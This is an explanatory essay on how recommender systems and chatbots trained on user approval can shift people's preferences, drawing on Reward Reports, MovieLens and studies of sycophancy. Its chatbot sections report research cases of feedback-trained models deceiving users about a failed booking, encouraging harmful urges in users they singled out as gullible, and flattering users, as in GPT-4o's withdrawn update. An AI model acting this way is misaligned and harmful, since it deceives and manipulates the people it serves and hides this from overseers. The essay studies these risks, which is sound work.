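People can also respond to a recommender by leaving. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give an example with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. The system finds something to recommend to 40 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. Everyone else leaves, and newcomers replace them in proportion to the groups' current shares of the audience, because people tend to join platforms that have others like them. If this repeats, the first group's expected share falls from 49.5 percent to about 26 percent after ten rounds and 11 percent after twenty.

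Over the same twenty rounds, the share of users who receive a recommendation rises from 45 to 49 percent. In the platform's records, the audience would seem to like what the system offers more and more, although no individual has changed. To distinguish this from a real change in preferences, researchers have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

### A document that changes with the system

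These models are all hypothetical. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert, Dean and colleagues designed a way to track what real systems do. In a Reward Report, designers write down what their system optimizes and what effects they expect, and they revise the document as they learn more. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, but the team intends the reports for any system that engineers repeatedly retrain on data from its own use.

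They distinguish three types of feedback, which they take from *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper by Gilbert, Lambert, Dean and Zick. For a film recommender, these would be:

- Control feedback: the system reacts to what it observes, under rules that stay the same. A user gives a comedy five stars, and the next page shows more comedies.
- Behaviour feedback: new data change the rules. Engineers retrain the model on the latest ratings.
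- Exogenous feedback: the world outside the system changes in response to it. Viewers' tastes shift, or studios start to make different films.

A shift in users' tastes stops being exogenous, or outside the system's control, once designers include it in their model and plan for it, as Dean and Morgenstern do. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that designers can ever do this for every effect of a system, so they want designers to record the rest in a document.

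A Reward Report has six sections: system details, optimization intent, institutional interface (who runs the system, whom it affects and how they can object), implementation, evaluation, and system maintenance. The maintenance section contains a changelog, a dated list of what the designers changed, why, and what they learned.

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the changelog with an invented example of a traffic controller at a motorway exit in California. In April 2021, officials note that the controller behaves oddly around diesel vehicles and begin tracking them separately. In June, residents of a nearby city complain about diesel traffic on their streets. The officials consult the earlier entries, work out that the controller has been diverting diesel vehicles away from the exit, and set up a task force. Without the April entry, they would have found it much harder to connect the complaints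 to the controller.

Developers already publish model cards, short documents that describe a trained model's performance and limits. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of these cards would not be enough. A card does not explain why the designers chose a learning method or what evidence would change their minds. Users who reach a model through a fixed interface may not notice when the company replaces the model. A card also covers only the model, while some important decisions lie outside it, as in the case of MovieLens.

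### What the MovieLens report contains

The GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota has run MovieLens since 1997. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for it from the site's published history up to March 2015. The system predicts how each user would rate each film, and then orders the films by

0.9 × (rank by predicted rating) + 0.1 × (rank by popularity),

where popularity is the number of ratings a film has received in the past ten days, and both ranks run from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. A film with ranks of 0.95 and 0.20 scores 0.875. One with ranks of 0.90 and 0.80 scores 0.89 and appears above it, although the system expects the user to like it less. A model card for the rating predictor would not need to mention this formula. Before version 4.0 of the site, which dates from November 2014, the order depended only on predicted ratings.

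The planning horizon is a single step, so the system does not account for how today's list might affect tomorrow's ratings. Gilbert and colleagues call this appropriate because MovieLens is not meant to shift what people watch, and they think any changes in taste are more likely to come from outside. But a system can shift tastes unintentionally, and they say the site's data are not detailed enough to detect this, so their view about outside causes is an assumption.

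The report lists several limitations of the data. Each timestamp shows when a user rated a film, which may be years after they watched it. Users rate only films they have seen and that appear on a page, and the system influences both. The system also displays its predicted rating next to each film, which may pull the user's own rating towards the prediction. Until 2014, new users had to rate 15 films before getting any recommendations, and 12.6 percent of them gave up, so the data also omit the least patient users.

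This also affects the harm study, because Chee and colleagues took their users' "inherent" tastes, p_0, from a later release of MovieLens ratings. If the site had already changed those tastes, p_0 is not really a starting point.

### Where a claim about preference change would go

Several fields in the Reward Report template could hold evidence of preference change, though none has that name. The table shows what Gilbert and colleagues entered in those fields for MovieLens and for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback.

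| Field | MovieLens | BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rank films one step ahead | Three possible goals, with no settled priority |
| Oversight metrics | Numbers of users, films, ratings and logins | Share of unsafe messages, users' ratings and comments |
| Environment | Tastes may change, probably for outside reasons | "Online environment, personal computers" |
| Measurement | Star ratings, with possible biases | Blank |
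| Data flow | Immediate use of new ratings, less frequent retraining | No published details of how or when Meta will retrain |
| Update triggers | A large change in oversight metrics, or many complaints | None specified by Meta |
| Changelog | Entries from 1997 to 2015 | No changes to the chatbot by January 2023 |

A MovieLens team could use these fields, without changing them, to check whether it was altering users' tastes. It could commit under oversight metrics to asking a random sample of users to re-rate the same 50 films every year. It could then specify under update triggers how much change would lead to a review, and record the results in the changelog. The team would also need a comparison group that saw recommendations from a different algorithm, to separate the site's influence from that of the outside world.

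Outsiders could not establish even the basic facts about BlenderBot 3. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report themselves, with help from Meta's team. Readers cannot tell whether a blank field means that Meta had not measured something, that Meta had kept the result private, or that the writers had nothing to add. The evaluations in the report would reveal little about lasting influence on users, because the paid testers exchanged only about 15 messages with the chatbot in each conversation.

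Publishing a template for Reward Reports does not oblige anyone to fill it in. Gilbert and colleagues rely on a system's designers to keep its report up to date. The designers know the most about the system's effects, but they often also have the strongest reasons not to disclose them. For example, a company that found it was shifting its users' tastes towards its most profitable content would gain little by recording this in a public changelog.

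Governments can require documentation. Gilbert and colleagues cite Canada, which requires its agencies to assess the risks of automated decision systems when they procure them, but they object that such rules often treat a system as if it never changed. Requiring Reward Reports would address that objection, but it would not by itself produce evidence about preferences. The MovieLens report has an entry in every row of the table, even though nobody had measured whether the site changed its users' tastes. A regulator who wanted to know would have to specify how to measure such changes, as well as what the report should contain.

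## What follows for AI systems that learn or influence human preferences?

Chatbots also learn from approval. Companies pay people to compare a chatbot's replies, and some collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users. They then train the chatbot's language model to write replies that would score well. Dean and Morgenstern's model is a reason to be careful with such scores.

### From approval to influence

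When a company rewards an AI system for users' approval, approval can rise because the system has learned what people want, or because it has changed them so that they now approve of what it already offered. The company can't tell which from the reward alone, so high approval does not show that the system serves the preferences people began with.

In the earlier example, a person who sees only comedies rates each one higher than the last. Someone with fixed tastes would give the same rising ratings if the system gradually found films that suited them better. An engineer who had the list of films as well as the ratings could tell the two apart, because only the first person would rate the same film higher later on.

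A system can change people's preferences without planning ahead, but planning adds an incentive to do so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a simple setting in which a system can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. If the new preferences yield more reward per round, the reward-maximizing plan over a long enough period is always to switch them. Shortening the planning period only partly helps, because a short-sighted system would choose clickbait for the immediate clicks even though it reduces trust later.

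### What carries over to chatbots

The feedback loop also arises in AI systems such as chatbots, but the method for controlling it mostly does not transfer. A chatbot composes each reply instead of choosing from a catalogue, so its designers cannot list the available items and balance them around a person's tastes, as the randomized policy requires. They also cannot use the simple check on repeated ratings, because the same reply rarely appears twice.

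Users can also tell a chatbot that they are tired of horror films, or ask it for help changing a habit, whereas a film site has to infer their tastes from ratings. Chatbots can also offer arguments and evidence. Few people would object if a chatbot influenced someone's diet by showing them good evidence. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, however, evidence, flattery and repetition would all appear as the same movement of the preference vector p.

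### A penalty for changing people

Researchers first tried to penalize unwanted influence in recommenders. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) proposed the idea, and Carroll and colleagues developed it in their 2022 paper. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten recommendations each, and used it to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had if the recommendations had been random. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of the three values.

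| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | -0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | -1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only current approval would pick the long-term recommender without the penalty. But that system's recommendations had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty corrected this but lowered current approval by about 30 percent, a drop the paper calls slight.

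These figures use the simulated users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues instead estimated preferences from behaviour, as a real company must, the recommenders' ranking stayed the same, but the worst one looked better than it was, with its score by initial preferences rising from -0.08 to 1.28. They had also designed the simulation to give recommenders an incentive to change users' preferences, by making users with certain tastes more predictable. The experiment shows that scores based on approval and on initial preferences can differ this much, but not how often they do.

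### Training on thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user could not see. Users tended to vote against replies that mentioned the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described an urge to take drugs or commit violence and approved of replies that encouraged them, so the chatbot learned to give such replies.

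The harmful encouragement emerged even when only 2 percent of users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from hints in their background, such as signs of gullibility, and behaved normally with everyone else. Adding standard safety data to the training reduced the behaviour only a little, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

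These conversations lasted one or two turns, so the experiment could not show a chatbot changing anyone's lasting preferences. It did show other ways that users' approval can be misleading. The booking chatbot deceived users about the facts, and the other chatbot satisfied an urge that a real person might regret acting on.

In a real case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

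A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but a small group of users had liked it, and OpenAI decided to release it.

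This was OpenAI's early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the votes from that of the other changes. The update was in use for only a few days, and neither account reports measuring users' preferences. So the case shows that users approved of a model OpenAI soon judged to be a mistake, but not that the model changed their preferences.

Votes on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had voted on, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

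The pattern changed when the conversation showed that harm had happened. When users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements against their own, approval was well below average, often because they regretted it. When they had adopted a false belief, approval was still above average, presumably because they did not know it was false. Delayed feedback can therefore correct some errors in immediate feedback, but only when people notice the harm.

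### Do chatbots change what people want?

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, looked for changes in preference during a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The 981 people in the final sample were asked before and after the trial whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human.

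The share who would choose an AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent in the personal group and from 24.9 to 34.4 percent in the free-choice group. It barely changed in the impersonal group, from 20.2 to 19.0 percent. The share who would choose a human fell by 10 percentage points in the personal group. This is the most direct evidence here of a change in preferences, but everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial compares kinds of conversation rather than use with non-use. The final sample was also well under half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because many did not complete the tasks or surveys. The results are self-reports from the end of the month, with no later follow-up.

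Two shorter experiments in the same paper suggest how the change happens. After five minutes of discussing an emotional experience with an AI, 70.1 percent of participants said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human stranger. The effect also held among people who had originally asked for a human. Those who talked to the AI had a higher opinion of its emotional support afterward, so part of the change probably came from correcting a low expectation, which is a different and less worrying process than biased assimilation.

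*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of sycophancy itself. The study randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. On average, they were still more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask their chatbot. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social interactions (5.51 points against 5.70), although it spent no less time with other people.

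The question about advice concerned the specific chatbot each person had used, so some participants may have liked the sycophantic product better without any change in what they look for in a confidant. The drop in social satisfaction is harder to explain this way, but satisfaction was an exploratory measure.

The neutral version made a useful comparison. In an earlier experiment with 800 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to treat users' actions as unreasonable, which makes it hard to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism.

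Approval can also fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month. At first, they found chatbots that sought a relationship with them 11 percentage points more engaging than chatbots that avoided one, but this appeal declined with exposure. Under biased assimilation, the appeal should have grown. A company that trained its chatbot on first impressions would overestimate how much people would like it a month later.

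The most popular chatbot is also not necessarily the most influential. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed a topic with one of several chatbot personas for about three exchanges. They rated the "objective" persona 3.66 for respect on average, and the most sycophantic one 4.47. Yet the objective persona moved opinions about 0.36 points towards disagreement with the statement under discussion, relative to the standard chatbot. The study measured opinions and ratings, not lasting preferences. Training on such ratings would favour the sycophantic persona, even if people who talked to the objective one had good reasons for changing their minds.

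### Which preferences should count?

Even a company that could measure all these changes would have to decide which preferences to serve. One person might find symphonies dull but ask a music service to help them acquire a taste for classical music. Another might have no interest in betting until a video site starts showing them gambling clips, and soon want more.

Dean and Morgenstern's model does not distinguish between developing a taste for a symphony and developing one for roulette videos, because repetition strengthens a faint liking in the same way for both. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in their 2024 framework, where changing the story behind an example can reverse our judgement of it without changing the mathematics.

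They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. The table shows whether each rule favours the new content for each person, assuming the same numbers for both. Over ten sessions, the system can show either a person's usual content, which is always worth 1 per session, or the new content. The new content is worth -1 per session under their initial preferences and 2 under their changed preferences, and one session of it is enough to change them. Without the system, their tastes would stay the same. The last column counts the listener's request as part of their initial preferences, so a classical session is worth 2 to them from the start.

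| Preferences that count | Gambling, or music judged by enjoyment alone | Music, if the request counts |
|---|---|---|
| Current ones in each session | Yes (17 against 10) | Yes |
| Final ones, for all sessions | Yes (20 against 10) | Yes |
| Initial ones, for all sessions | No (-10 against 10) | Yes |
| Those the person would have had without the system | No | Yes |
| Current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | No |
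| Current ones, with no planning beyond one session | No | Yes |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| All of them: no version of the person may be worse off than without the system | No | Yes |

A general rule based only on enjoyment cannot distinguish someone the system draws into gambling from a listener who learns to like symphonies. Rules that serve current or final preferences allow the first change, and most of the others prevent the second. The cases differ because the listener asked for the change. The goal of keeping preferences stationary would still prevent it, because that goal makes no exception for requests.

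Following users' requests doesn't solve every problem. After a few weeks of clips, the second person may also ask for more. If the company measures their "initial" preferences only then, its system will cater to the new taste, and may even steer them back to gambling if they start to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If the listener still finds symphonies boring after three months, they should be able to withdraw their request. But a recovering gambler who asks the site to hide all betting content may want that request to be hard to withdraw.

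Later work tries to separate good changes from bad ones by how they come about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in moral preferences and suggests giving more weight to judgements that people reach after considering all the information. This standard would count against a betting site that hid the odds of winning, but it is less useful for judging the case of someone who knows the odds and has come to enjoy betting anyway.

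Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that preferences have several layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The listener's boredom and their request belong to different layers, which a single vector p cannot represent. They want designers to govern how preferences develop, so that people are protected from manipulation, change their preferences based on accurate information, and endorse the changes on reflection. This proposal fits both cases better than any row of the table. But the system may have already changed the person who is reflecting.

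### Should a system try to keep preferences still?

A general goal of keeping preferences stationary would rule out much of what people want from AI. A tutor or therapy chatbot that left its users exactly as they were would have failed. The goal can also require active interference. Dean and Morgenstern's randomized policy pulls people back when their tastes drift, whatever the cause, so if someone came home from a concert with a new love of opera, the policy would gradually undo it. Carroll and colleagues had already said in 2022 that they did not want a system that tried to keep preferences static.

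The goal is easier to defend as a default for recommenders, because most of their users haven't asked to change. Several proposals would allow exceptions to it or replace it with something less strict.

Requiring consent would let the music service do what its listener asked while keeping the video site from changing its viewer's preferences. Consent works best when people give it before the influence begins and can review it later. Letting people choose between systems protects them less. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

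A no-system baseline would allow the preference changes that would have happened anyway. For recommenders, random recommendations are a rough substitute, although these would also change people if mere exposure shapes preferences. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, since random text is useless and the real alternative might be a friend, a search engine or another chatbot. An experiment can include a group without the chatbot, but this becomes harder once nearly everyone uses one. The baseline may also be bad, for example if a person was already drifting towards gambling.

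Limits on the size of shifts are simpler, and a company could build them into training as a penalty. But they restrict large changes even when someone asked for them, and they permit small changes that nobody wanted. They must also apply to the total shift, because a limit of one degree per recommendation would still allow a person's tastes to turn 90 degrees after 90 recommendations.

A chatbot company could monitor changes in its users' preferences without agreement on which preferences count. It could run repeated surveys with a comparison group, like those suggested earlier for MovieLens, and publish the results in a Reward Report. Dean and colleagues say that services built on language models also need formal interaction models.

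Averages alone would not be enough, because a chatbot can treat a few vulnerable users differently, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did. If 2 percent of users shifted by a full standard deviation and the rest stayed the same, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that shift. Companies would do better to look for the users who had changed most and ask them whether they had wanted to change.
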